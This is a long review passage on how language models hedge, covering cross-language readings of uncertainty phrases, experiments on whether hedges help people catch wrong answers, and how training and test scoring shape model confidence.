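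Asking for an explanation made most models more consistent, but it led to errors in some small ones. GPT-5.4 nano once put "impossible" at 90%. An open OpenAI model gave "almost certain" a 1% chance because it estimated how often anyone would type the text of the prompt. The study tested each word or phrase by itself, so it can't show whether the bias Belem's team found in full sentences persists in newer models.

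### Why a hedge needs a range

An average reading, such as 70% for "very likely", hides how much readers differ. Terranova and colleagues instead fitted a curve to each phrase, in seven languages. They had GPT-5 mini write answers to multiple-choice questions at four levels of certainty, and selected 80 answers in each language. Native speakers marked the lowest and highest probability the AI seemed to assign to its answer.

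A single average can hide how much readers disagree about a hedge. In an invented example, three people read "I'd guess B". One thinks the model is 10% to 30% sure, another 20% to 50%, and the third 50% to 80%. The midpoints of these ranges average 40%, which lies outside two of the three ranges. A phrase that everyone reads as 35% to 45% would have the same average, so the average alone doesn't distinguish the two phrases.

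The team instead used a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose two parameters set its centre and its width. For each reader, they calculated the share of the curve that falls inside that person's range, and chose the parameters that maximise

Σ log(share of the curve inside the reader's range)

This is the same as maximising the product of the shares. Two curves with an average of 40% compare as follows:

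| | Wide curve, Beta(2, 3) | Narrow curve, Beta(8, 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Share inside 10–30% | 29.6% | 18.2% |
| Share inside 20–50% | 50.7% | 79.7% |
| Share inside 50–80% | 28.5% | 18.0% |
| Product of the shares | 0.043 | 0.026 |

The wide curve fits better because it gives more probability to the first and third readers' interpretations. It also changes how the phrase counts in a calibration score. The researcher can count 34% of the answer towards the bin from 20% to 40%, 30% towards the bin from 40% to 60%, and the rest towards the other bins, instead of putting the whole answer in one bin at 40%.

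When readers agree, the formula can produce a fitted curve that makes a phrase look more precise than they found it. For example, if their ranges are 20–60%, 30–70% and 40–80%, a curve that lies entirely between 40% and 60% gets a perfect score, although every reader gave a range 40 points wide.

### Seven languages compared

Terranova and colleagues recruited ten people per language and excluded those who failed their quality checks:

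| Language | Raters kept | Average range | Phrases that split readers into two separate groups, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 38.7–61.3% | 11 |
| French | 10 | 37.2–62.5% | 4 |
| German | 10 | 36.5–60.8% | 3 |
| Italian | 10 | 47.2–68.8% | 11 |
| Japanese | 9 | 34.3–59.9% | 20 |
| Chinese | 8 | 41.3–65.6% | 1 |
| Hindi | 7 | 39.0–68.0% | 10 |

Japanese readers gave lower values to the high-certainty phrases than readers of the other languages did. Italian and Hindi readers gave higher values to the phrases meant to convey the least certainty, but at the next level up, English and German readers gave higher values than they did. Differences between languages were smallest for moderate phrases.

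In most of the English splits, only one person disagreed with the rest. In Japanese, 8 of the 20 phrases had at least two people in the minority. One of these phrases means roughly "I really don't have confidence, but I'll go with B for now". Some readers took this double hedge to mean almost no confidence, and others took it to mean low to moderate confidence.

With seven to ten raters per language, one unusual person can noticeably change an average. The comparison also mixes differences between readers with differences between phrases, because GPT-5 mini wrote a separate set of phrases for each language. If its "high-certainty" Japanese phrases were milder than its Italian ones, Japanese readers were right to rate them lower. The quality checks also removed people who put the minimum for a high-certainty phrase below 40% or the maximum for a low-certainty phrase above 60%. Some of those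 people were probably careless, but others may have understood the phrases differently, which is what the study set out to measure.

The team then used these ratings to compare four signals of confidence in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To score a hedge that nobody had rated, they looked up the most similar rated phrases, which was off by 7.5 points on average. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten repeated answers, then hedges, then percentages. Some hedges conveyed less than 25% confidence, which is too low for a question with four options because a random guess would be right 25% of the time.

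In a test of five models on questions without answer options, hedges were slightly better calibrated than token probabilities, with an expected calibration error of 0.49 compared with 0.54. Both figures are very poor. Both signals also had an AUROC of only about 0.56, where 0.5 is chance, so neither helped much in finding the wrong answers.

Calibration was best in English, although the difference from French could be due to chance. Models also answered more questions correctly in English, which explains part of the gap, but language still made a difference after the team adjusted for accuracy. So a company that has checked its chatbot's hedges only in English will probably overestimate how well calibrated they are in Japanese or Hindi.

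### When models hedge more and readers discount it

A chatbot that hedges more in Japanese than in English may not leave Japanese users safer from its mistakes, because they may take the hedges less seriously than English users do. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) measured both how much models hedge and how seriously users take the hedges in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*.

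One study tested GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models on 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages. The prompts included ten example answers with epistemic markers, five expressing certainty and five uncertainty. People then rated GPT-4o's markers as weak, moderate or strong, and classifiers trained on those ratings sorted the Llama models' markers. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's markers were weak, compared with 4% in English. Strong markers made up 42% of the total in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. These differences broadly match what linguists have observed in human speakers of these languages.

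The counts depend on how raters understood each phrase, though. Raters classed the Japanese for "I think it's X" as weak but the French and German equivalents as moderate. They classed "it's probably X" as weak in German and moderate in French. GPT-4o often omitted the requested marker, and the team excluded those answers. Only 29% of its English answers contained one, compared with 77% of its Japanese answers.

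To study how people read hedges, the team recruited 45 people bilingual in English and French, 45 in English and German, and 45 in English and Japanese. Each person played a version of Zhou's trivia game, with 30 difficult geography questions in each language. Because the same people played in both languages, individual differences in caution can't explain the results. The English-Japanese group used answers with weak, moderate and strong markers more often in Japanese than in English. The English-French and English-German groups treated weak and moderate markers much the same in both languages.

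Rathi's team then multiplied two rates, the share of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong and the share of strongly worded answers that people used:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Strongly worded answers that people used | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Product | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

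By this measure, the risk was about 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English. For Llama 3.1 8B, which made many more errors, the risk was 25% in English and 55% in Japanese.

The product covers only strongly worded answers and ignores how often a model gives them. In English, 42 out of 100 marked answers were strong, and 7.5% of those, or about 3 answers, would mislead someone. In Japanese, 59% were weak, so the strong share must have been below 41%. Strong answers would mislead fewer people than in English only if that share was below about 27%, so the total could be higher or lower. A full comparison would also have to count the weakly worded wrong answers that people used, and Japanese readers used weakly worded answers more readily. The study shows convincingly that extra hedging in Japanese doesn't guarantee extra caution, but its evidence that the two effects cancel out is less convincing.

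Japanese readers relied more on strong phrases in Rathi's study, although Terranova and colleagues found that they rated such phrases lower. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Terranova's raters judged how sure the AI seemed, while Rathi's participants decided whether to use its answer. In a language where people routinely soften what they say, a reader can hear doubt in a sentence and still find the answer good enough to use. The two studies also used different phrases.

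The three models in Rathi's study are from 2024 and well behind current ones, so the error rates are out of date. How people read Japanese hedges has probably changed much less. However, everyone in the study spoke English at an advanced level, and people who read only Japanese might respond differently.

### Could chatbots share one vocabulary?

Kent tried to solve this by giving each hedge a fixed meaning. Several organisations have since done the same, but their definitions differ. "Likely" means 55% to 80% in the US intelligence standard that Wintle and colleagues tested. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists it as 60% to 90% for NATO, 66% to 90% for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and 66% to 100% for the IPCC. A chatbot that is 95% sure could call its answer "likely" under the IPCC's definition but not under the other three.

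Choosing one definition would help developers test whether a model uses the word consistently, but it would help readers less, since they rarely look up definitions. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that giving people a conversion table only slightly improved their understanding of the IPCC's terms.

Translating an English list would create further problems. Tang and colleagues put their questions to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in English and Chinese. The median reading of "we doubt" differed between the two languages by 40 points for GPT-4 and 65 points for GPT-3.5. One possible reason is that a common Chinese verb for "doubt", *huaiyi*, can also mean "suspect", which nearly reverses the meaning of the hedge. Even phrases that translate well can differ in force, as the Japanese for "I think" seems to.

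Separate lists for each language would avoid such errors, but most of the disagreement would remain. In Terranova's data, the midpoints of the average ranges differ by 11 points between Italian and Japanese, the two languages furthest apart. Wintle's English-speaking readers often differed by more than that over the word "unlikely". No list can remove such differences, though a good one would leave out "possible" and use positive phrases rather than negative ones where it can.

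Putting a number next to the word helps more. In Budescu's study, it doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme phrases and brought interpretations in different countries closer together, according to Fordham University. A chatbot could do this automatically, writing "probably (about 70%)" in any language. But the percentages that models gave when asked were the worst calibrated of the four signals in Terranova's multiple-choice tests. A developer could instead derive the number from repeated answers to the same question, then correct it using questions with known answers in each language the chatbot supports.

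## Whether people notice hedges and decide better with them

Readers may understand a hedge and still ignore it, or they may take it seriously but make no better decisions because they distrust right and wrong answers alike. Experiments on hedging therefore have to measure three outcomes separately: whether people notice a hedge, whether they rely on the answer less, and whether they get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

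Suppose a chatbot gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and a user accepts 90% of each. The chatbot then starts hedging, and the user accepts only 60% of each. The user has noticed the hedges and relies on the chatbot less, but has given up 18 right answers to avoid 12 wrong ones. If the user had instead accepted 85% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, the hedges would have cost 3 right answers and prevented 20 errors. The difference between these two reactions shows up in the acceptance gap:

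acceptance gap = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

The gap is 0 points after the first reaction and 45 after the second.

### Reliance on plain statements

In the version of Zhou's trivia game used in *Relying on the Unreliable*, 25 people saw only the opening words of each answer. Nearly 90% relied on the answer after a booster, and about as many did after a plain statement such as "The answer is". After a hedge, about 90% chose to look up the answer.

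People may therefore rely as much on a chatbot that states a guess plainly as on one that says it is certain. This matters because about three-quarters of the wrong answers in Sadi's experiment had no hedge. The game probably exaggerates the effect of wording, though, since the players had little else to judge by.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), a study led by Mark Steyvers at UC Irvine, found that people also tend to overestimate the accuracy of models' answers. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length didn't make it more accurate. This complicates experiments on hedging, because a hedge makes an answer longer.

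In three further versions of the trivia game, each with 25 new people, players saw the AI's whole answer and got feedback after each of 50 rounds. Half of the answers were wrong, and players could win or lose points only by relying on the AI. In one version, the AI always used boosters for right answers and hedges for wrong ones. In another, it also used boosters for five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Players in that version scored lower in the early rounds, and still did after the wording became reliable. Perhaps the early confident errors had made them doubt later confident answers that were right.

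### "I'm not sure, but" in answers to medical questions

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges in a more realistic task. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that are hard to answer with a quick search, and let them use any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The team adapted these answers from real ones by Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight were right.

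Of the four groups, one had no AI and one saw AI answers without hedges. For the other two, half of the AI's answers, chosen at random, opened with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
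| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

People in the group without AI gave the same answer as the AI 58.4% of the time. Compared with no hedges, first-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and their confidence in it, and significantly raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges changed all three in the same directions, but by less, and the changes could be due to chance. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, mistakenly report that this experiment found no gain in accuracy.

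Hedges placed at random give no information about which answers are wrong, but they could still help because people had a better source than the AI. The AI was right half the time, while people without it were right 74% of the time, nearly always after searching the internet. Any hedge that made people look elsewhere was therefore likely to help, whichever answer it was attached to. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own search for 23% of the answers without a hedge and 34% of those with one.

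An exploratory analysis of how often people's final answers were correct shows what the hedges gained and cost:

| | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Both kinds of hedge raised people's accuracy when the AI was wrong more than they lowered it when the AI was right. The AI was right half the time, so accuracy rose overall. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted the same way, a random first-person hedge would have lowered their accuracy by about 2 points and an impersonal one by about 9. The results don't support adding hedges at random to a chatbot that is usually right.

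Much of the first-person group's advantage came from cases where the AI didn't hedge. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, this group answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. The comparison is rough because these estimates come from separate statistical models. Still, the hedges may have made people warier of the AI in general. That would also fit their lower willingness to use it, which a company might see as a drawback.

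People also had different ideas about why the AI hedged. Of the 186 people in the two groups that saw hedges, 102 thought it couldn't answer the question properly, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it was trying to sound human or avoid blame. First-person hedges more often led people to mention the AI's own limits (20.7%, compared with 7.4% for impersonal hedges). Someone who thinks a hedge is for legal protection has less reason to check the answer.

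### Hedging the wrong moves in a puzzle

Poelitz and colleagues tested what happens when hedges mark the right places. They used recordings of a puzzle that a person and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, had solved together. The person (the Helper) could see a target pattern of four pieces, and the model (the Worker) could see 24 pieces, many of them alike. The Helper described a piece, and the Worker chose one and placed it. If the Helper asked for "the pink spiral piece" and there were two, one clockwise and one counter-clockwise, the Worker could easily pick the wrong one.

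In these recordings, the Helper couldn't see the Worker's board and had to judge each move from the Worker's message, which often just repeated the Helper's own vague description. Only 36% of the moves in the study were right.

The researchers showed the recordings to 210 people in the UK, who took the Helper's side. After a move, participants rated how likely it was to be right and how confident the Worker sounded. They then chose whether to accept it, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. Each person saw one of five versions:

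| What participants saw | How confident the Worker sounded (0 to 100) | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Acceptance gap, in points | Share of accepted moves that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 85.5 | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 | 36% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 85.7 | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 | 44% |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 58.5 | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 | 53% |
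| Description, with hedges where the model was uncertain | 56.6 | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 | 40% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 83.3 | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 | 55% |

The last column follows from the acceptance rates if 36% of the moves are right.

With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often, so their judgments were no better than guesses. The precise description alone cut acceptance of wrong moves from 78% to 57%, because people could compare the piece they had asked for with the piece the Worker had placed. Adding hedges on the wrong moves cut it to 36%. The description and the hedges each accounted for about half of the improvement, though the hedges' effect only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

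People who saw these hedges made decisions about as good as those of people who could see the board, but the two groups had very different impressions of the Worker. Seeing the board exposed the Worker's mistakes without making the Worker sound less confident, so people can catch errors even when the wording doesn't change.

The researchers used the answer key to place these hedges. No chatbot has one, so they also tried hedging the moves on which the model's own uncertainty was high. These hedges made the Worker sound just as unsure, so people noticed them. But people accepted fewer right moves and more wrong ones than when the hedges followed the answer key, and the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong moves shrank to 10 points.

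That gap is smaller than the one the description produced without hedges. Poelitz's team conclude that badly placed hedges can do more harm than good. The evidence that these hedges did harm is weaker than the evidence that they failed to help, because the drop in acceptance of right moves, from 79% to 60%, could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The hedges based on the answer key were clearly better than those based on the model's uncertainty.

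Message length can't explain these results, because the three versions with descriptions differed by only about two words on average. However, participants were judging recordings, and nothing happened after they made a choice. In a live puzzle, they could have asked which spiral the Worker meant and used the reply.

### Why the placement of hedges decides the result

If a hedge lowers acceptance by the same amount wherever it appears, its effect on the acceptance gap depends on how much more often it marks wrong answers than right ones:

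change in gap = drop in acceptance per hedge × (share of wrong answers hedged − share of right answers hedged)

When the researchers hedged wrong moves, acceptance of those moves fell by about 25 points, from 59% to 34%. They hedged about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones, so the formula predicts a gain of 25 × (0.5 − 0) = 12.5 points. The actual gain was larger, about 16 points, partly because people also accepted fewer of the wrong moves that had no hedge (37%, compared with 51% in the group without hedges). Seeing some hedges may have prompted people to read all the descriptions more carefully.

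The formula predicts no gain from hedging half of the answers at random, because the two shares are equal. The hedges based on the model's uncertainty were only slightly better than random. They marked 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69% of them were on errors. Random hedges would have been on errors 64% of the time on average, because 64% of all the moves were wrong.

These hedges also reduced acceptance of right moves more than wrong ones. Acceptance fell from 87% to 49% for right moves, about 37 points, and from 57% to 41% for wrong moves, 16 points. A likely reason is that the descriptions had already made people suspicious of many wrong moves, while people still trusted most of the right ones. The figures for right moves come from just 13 moves, so the size of that drop is uncertain. But if misplaced hedges do more harm than well-placed ones do good, a model has to place them considerably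 better than chance for them to help at all.

Even poorly placed hedges can help when people can check a better source. Kim's participants could search the internet, so even a random hedge could prompt them to look up the right answer. In the puzzle, people had only the message and sometimes a description of the piece, so a hedge could improve their decisions mainly by marking the moves that were more likely to be wrong.

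In some tasks, a model's own confidence can be a good enough guide to where to put hedges. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* found that when the wording of explanations matched the model's internal confidence, people's confidence was better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The puzzle study most likely got a different result because its uncertainty signal was worse. Published methods usually separate right answers from wrong ones reasonably well on factual questions, but GPT-4.1's uncertainty about moves in the puzzle study did no better than chance (AUROC 0.5).

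### How the model could be wrong without being uncertain

The AUROC was better across all 554 moves that Poelitz's team analysed, 53% of which were right. The team compared three estimates of GPT-4.1's confidence in the piece it had placed. The first was the probability of the token that named the piece, and the second was that probability corrected for overconfidence. For the third, they asked the model in a separate request how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the one the Helper meant.

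| Estimate | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 97% | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Corrected token probability | 53% | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Probabilities the model gave on request | 55% | 0.15 | 0.65 |

The correction removed nearly all of the overconfidence but did not improve discrimination, which is how well the probabilities separate right moves from wrong ones. The probabilities the model gave when asked were also well calibrated on average, but they discriminated no better than the raw token probabilities.

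The researchers hedged whenever the entropy of the 24 probabilities exceeded 1.34, slightly less than the entropy of an even split between four pieces. They used natural logarithms, so the maximum possible entropy was 3.18.

This signal was sensitive to vague instructions. The researchers rewrote the Helper's messages in several steps, from a full description with the piece's number to "Place the next piece". Each vaguer step lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by about 21 points and raised its entropy by 0.31. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, showed the same pattern and became much less likely to place a piece at all.

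Similar-looking pieces caused a different kind of error. When the researchers filled the board with pieces that resembled the target, accuracy fell by 12 to 25 points per step, but entropy rose by only 0.05 to 0.19. The models usually didn't divide their confidence among the similar pieces. With images of the board, the piece GPT-4.1 rated most likely changed on 38% of turns, and 79% of those changes were to a lookalike. The model was then almost as confident in the wrong piece as it had been in the right one.

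Many of these errors are what Yona calls honest mistakes, so faithful hedging would not warn the Helper about them. In these cases, a precise description of the chosen piece is more useful than a report of the model's confidence, because the Helper knows which piece is correct.

GPT-5.5's entropy predicted its errors better than GPT-4.1's did, but still only weakly. If each model hedged the half of its moves with the highest entropy, GPT-5.5 would hedge 68% of its wrong moves and 41% of its right ones, while GPT-4.1 would hedge 57% of its wrong moves and 46% of its right ones. If a hedge lowered a move's chance of acceptance by 25 percentage points, the formula predicts that the gap in acceptance between right and wrong moves would grow by about 7 points for GPT-5.5 and 3 for GPT-4.1.

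The models could also have asked which piece the Helper meant. When they saw images of the board, GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5 asked twice as often on turns where the original Worker had gone wrong (22%) as on turns where the Worker had been right (11%), so its questions were reasonably well placed. This difference disappeared when GPT-5 saw a text description of the board instead.

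### Uncertainty shown for each word, step or answer

A single hedge can't show which part of a long answer is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detail helps. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and again made half of the answers right. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw one of these displays:

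- a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole answer
- a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each
- red shading behind individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. The group without a display was right 65.7% of the time, and the others between 61.7% and 64.8%.

People agreed with the AI more often when some of its words were shaded (73.0%) than when there was no display (67.4%). This may be because the unshaded words looked as though someone had checked them. The shading was a poor guide to which facts were doubtful, because it was based on word probabilities, which also reflect doubt about phrasing. Some participants found that it directed their attention usefully, while others called it "visual noise".

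The diagram of arguments made people check less. They clicked on a source for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% without a display, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. They didn't agree with the AI any more often. The researchers suggest that people studied the diagram instead of checking outside sources. If so, it was a poor substitute, because the model that gave the answer had also produced the arguments and their scores.

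Both the diagram and the single score made people less confident in their final answers. This may have been an improvement, because people who saw no display rated their confidence at 4.25 out of 5 while getting about a third of the questions wrong.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of detail, because each display also used a different design and a different way of estimating uncertainty. The team left the estimates uncorrected to reflect what current systems could show, and some participants noticed that the scores didn't match the quality of the answers. Better estimates might have produced better decisions. The results are only indirect evidence about hedges in words.

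### What users do in real conversations

People in experiments know someone is watching how they respond. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) looked for similar effects in 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of chatbot conversations, where each exchange is an answer and the user's next message. A language model sorted the messages into those that accepted the answer, checked it ("Are you sure?"), challenged it ("That's wrong, it was Monday") or did none of these. That left 368,644 exchanges in which the user had responded to something checkable. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of them.

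People checked slightly more often after hedged answers. The ratio of checking to accepting was 1.10 times as high as for similar answers without a hedge (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.14). If unhedged answers were followed by 12 checks for every 100 acceptances, hedged ones would be followed by about 13. The ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.04 times as high for hedged answers.

The pattern varied with the task. In conversations that began with a request for technical help, users were a little more likely to check a hedged answer (1.08) but less likely to challenge it (0.86). A user told that a fault "may be" in the power cable might ask how to find out, and has less reason to object than if the chatbot had stated it as fact.

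These ratios can't show how many users noticed the hedges. A user who reads "I think" and decides the answer is good enough leaves the same record as one who overlooks the hedge. So does a user who notices the hedge and looks the answer up elsewhere, because the records don't include web searches or clicks on sources. All three count as accepting the answer if they continue the conversation. The data don't include exchanges in which the user left after the answer, perhaps to check it.

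Some of the extra checking may also have causes other than the hedge. Chatbots may hedge more on difficult questions, and users may doubt those answers for other reasons. Biswas and Lin adjusted for the topic of the opening message, the length of the answer, the model and the position in the conversation, but not for how difficult the question was or how plausible the answer looked.

An error in the measurement could work in the opposite direction. The researchers identified hedges by searching for a list of expressions, but in a check of about 20 flagged answers, only 72% expressed uncertainty. Counting unhedged answers as hedged would tend to hide part of a real effect. The small ratio could therefore mean that many users notice hedges or that very few do. It also can't show whether users checked the answers that needed it, because nobody assessed whether the answers were right.

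The features of an answer, including its wording, did not predict well what users did next. The topic, purpose and stage of the conversation predicted it only slightly better. Checking and challenging were also concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned at least 71% of the answers.

### Routine disclaimers

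Many chatbots display a standing warning that they can make mistakes. Because the warning applies to right and wrong answers alike, by the formula above it can't widen the acceptance gap. It could still help by leading people to check more, as long as they keep noticing it.

In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short passages of advice on health, finance and AI. Some passages had no disclaimer, and others had one in small print at the end, in bold at the end or in a banner at the top. Participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them from 1 to 5. The averages ranged from 3.12 to 3.40, and the differences could be due to chance.

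The 3.12 rating came from passages that had no disclaimer. People reported a moderate influence from a warning they hadn't been shown, so their ratings are weak evidence about the effect of real warnings. Banners on the AI passages were rated 3.11, almost the same as no disclaimer, though Todkar interprets that rating as low and as a sign that people had learned to overlook the banners. One participant commented that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased that person's confidence in the information.

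Biswas and Lin found that in real conversations, users did more checking (a ratio of 1.47) and made more challenges (1.67) after answers containing disclaimers. These ratios are larger than those for hedges, but chatbots may add disclaimers mostly to answers on sensitive subjects, which users might question anyway. These disclaimers were part of the answers, not the permanent notice below the chat window.

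### Whether people noticed the hedges

The puzzle experiment gives the clearest sign that people can notice hedges. For the wrong moves that the researchers chose to hedge, participants rated the Worker's apparent confidence at 36 out of 100, compared with 87 for the same moves without a hedge. But participants knew they would have to rate how confident the Worker sounded, so they had a reason to study its wording that ordinary users don't have.

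When describing what they had done, 11 of the 186 participants in Kim's study who saw hedges wrote that the AI's uncertainty had led them to check its links, 13 that it had led them to search for themselves, and 10 that it was why they had disagreed with an answer. These numbers are a minimum for how many people noticed the hedges, because participants didn't have to mention them. Kim also asked in the questionnaire when and why the AI had expressed uncertainty, which told everyone that it had.

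Neither experiment tracked people's eyes or tested their memory of the hedges. Researchers could test more directly whether people notice hedges by having them use a chatbot for an ordinary task and then asking, without warning, which of its answers had sounded unsure. If people overlook "I think" in the middle of a paragraph, designers might help by moving it to the start or highlighting it. If people remember the hedge but used the answer anyway, as the bilingual participants in Rathi's study sometimes did with weakly worded answers, making the hedge more visible would probably change little.

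## How training shapes hedging and whether it can be made reliable

Making hedges easier to notice helps only if models hedge in the right places. Unless specially prompted, models state most of their wrong answers without a hedge, partly because of how developers train and test them.

### Why models sound surer than they should

Developers turn a base model into a chatbot by training it on example conversations and usually on human preferences. Raters choose the better of two responses, a program called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

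*Relying on the Unreliable* traces confident wording to preference training. When asked for epistemic markers, base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 wrote more hedges than boosters, as did a version of GPT-3 trained only on examples. Versions with preference training wrote more boosters than hedges.

The researchers also gave a public reward model questions about capital cities, each followed by a common way to begin an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, boosters 0.82 and hedges −1.86. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to drop hedges first and then boosters, leaving the plain statements that chatbots mostly write today.

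The human choices used to train the reward model showed a much weaker bias than the model did. In four collections of rated text, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so raters marked hedges down without favouring boosters. Raters may have rejected some hedged texts because the answers were wrong, since models hedge wrong answers more often than right ones.

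The reward model seems to have exaggerated this bias. Under the formula that most reward models use, a 5.89-point gap between a plain opening and a hedged one means odds of about 360 to 1 that a rater would choose the plain one. Nothing in the rated texts suggests a preference that strong, although scores for openings on their own may not carry over to complete answers.

Tests can also discourage models from admitting doubt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores none. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know", and developers compete on these tests.

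Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the test's instructions and deduct t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. Suppose the model that answered 1964 to the Kenya question has a well-calibrated confidence of 70%:

| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
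|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (the usual test) | 0 | 0.70 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.40 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.20 | "I don't know" |
| 90% | 9 | −2.00 | "I don't know" |

The paper gives the penalty for a 75% target as 2, but its own formula gives 3.

This argument is better at explaining why models guess than why they state their guesses without hedging. A grader who accepts "1963" will normally accept "I think it was 1963", so the hedge doesn't affect the score. Confidence targets wouldn't change that, because a model could get the best possible score using only plain statements and refusals. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that there are other ways to signal doubt. A test would encourage hedging only if its score depended on how certain the answer sounds, as the reward used by Band's team does.

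### What instruction tuning does to confidence

In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on three sets of multiple-choice questions. They took each model's most probable option as its answer, then asked the model for the probability that this answer was right. Some of the results, before and after instruction tuning, were:

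| Model and test | Stated confidence | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school science | 49% → 90% | 82% → 82% | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, academic subjects | 48% → 92% | 64% → 68% | 0.17 → 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, common sense | 47% → 91% | 71% → 76% | 0.24 → 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, common sense | 48% → 92% | 57% → 69% | 0.25 → 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, common sense | 27% → 39% | 85% → 83% | 0.59 → 0.47 |

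Stated confidence rose in all nine combinations of model and test. Accuracy rose significantly in only four, and by much less.

Higher confidence was sometimes an improvement, though. The base version of Llama answered 82% of the science questions correctly, but its stated confidence was only 49%, so the rise to 90% brought its confidence closer to its accuracy. Stated confidence became better calibrated in six of the nine combinations. A base model has had little training in following requests, so its low percentages may reflect a poor grasp of the question rather than real doubt.

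Token probabilities became less well calibrated in all nine. Terranova and colleagues found the same split in their multilingual tests, where instruction tuning improved the calibration of stated confidence but worsened that of internal confidence. In Zhang's comparison, both became less well calibrated. The results for stated confidence therefore conflict, but in all these studies instruction tuning worsened the calibration of internal confidence, which is what a faithful hedge would express.

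### Prompting a model to monitor itself

The easiest way to make hedging more reliable is to improve the prompt. *MetaFaith* tested 16 models on 10 datasets, including trivia, mathematics and school science. When the prompt didn't ask for hedging, the models' average faithfulness scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5. Choosing the best of several simple prompts for each model and dataset raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62.

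The team then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write longer instructions inspired by metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. The most successful kind described the model as very good at sensing its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedges. With these instructions, GPT-4o mini scored 0.75 on PopQA, up from 0.57 with a simple request, and Llama 3.1 70B scored between 0.72 and 0.74, up from 0.53.

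The same instructions worked on all ten datasets, with average gains of up to 0.24 over the simple request. Human judges preferred the resulting answers 83% of the time. The paper reports little change in accuracy. However, *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, a 2026 paper by several of the same researchers, lists lower accuracy as a drawback of this kind of prompting.

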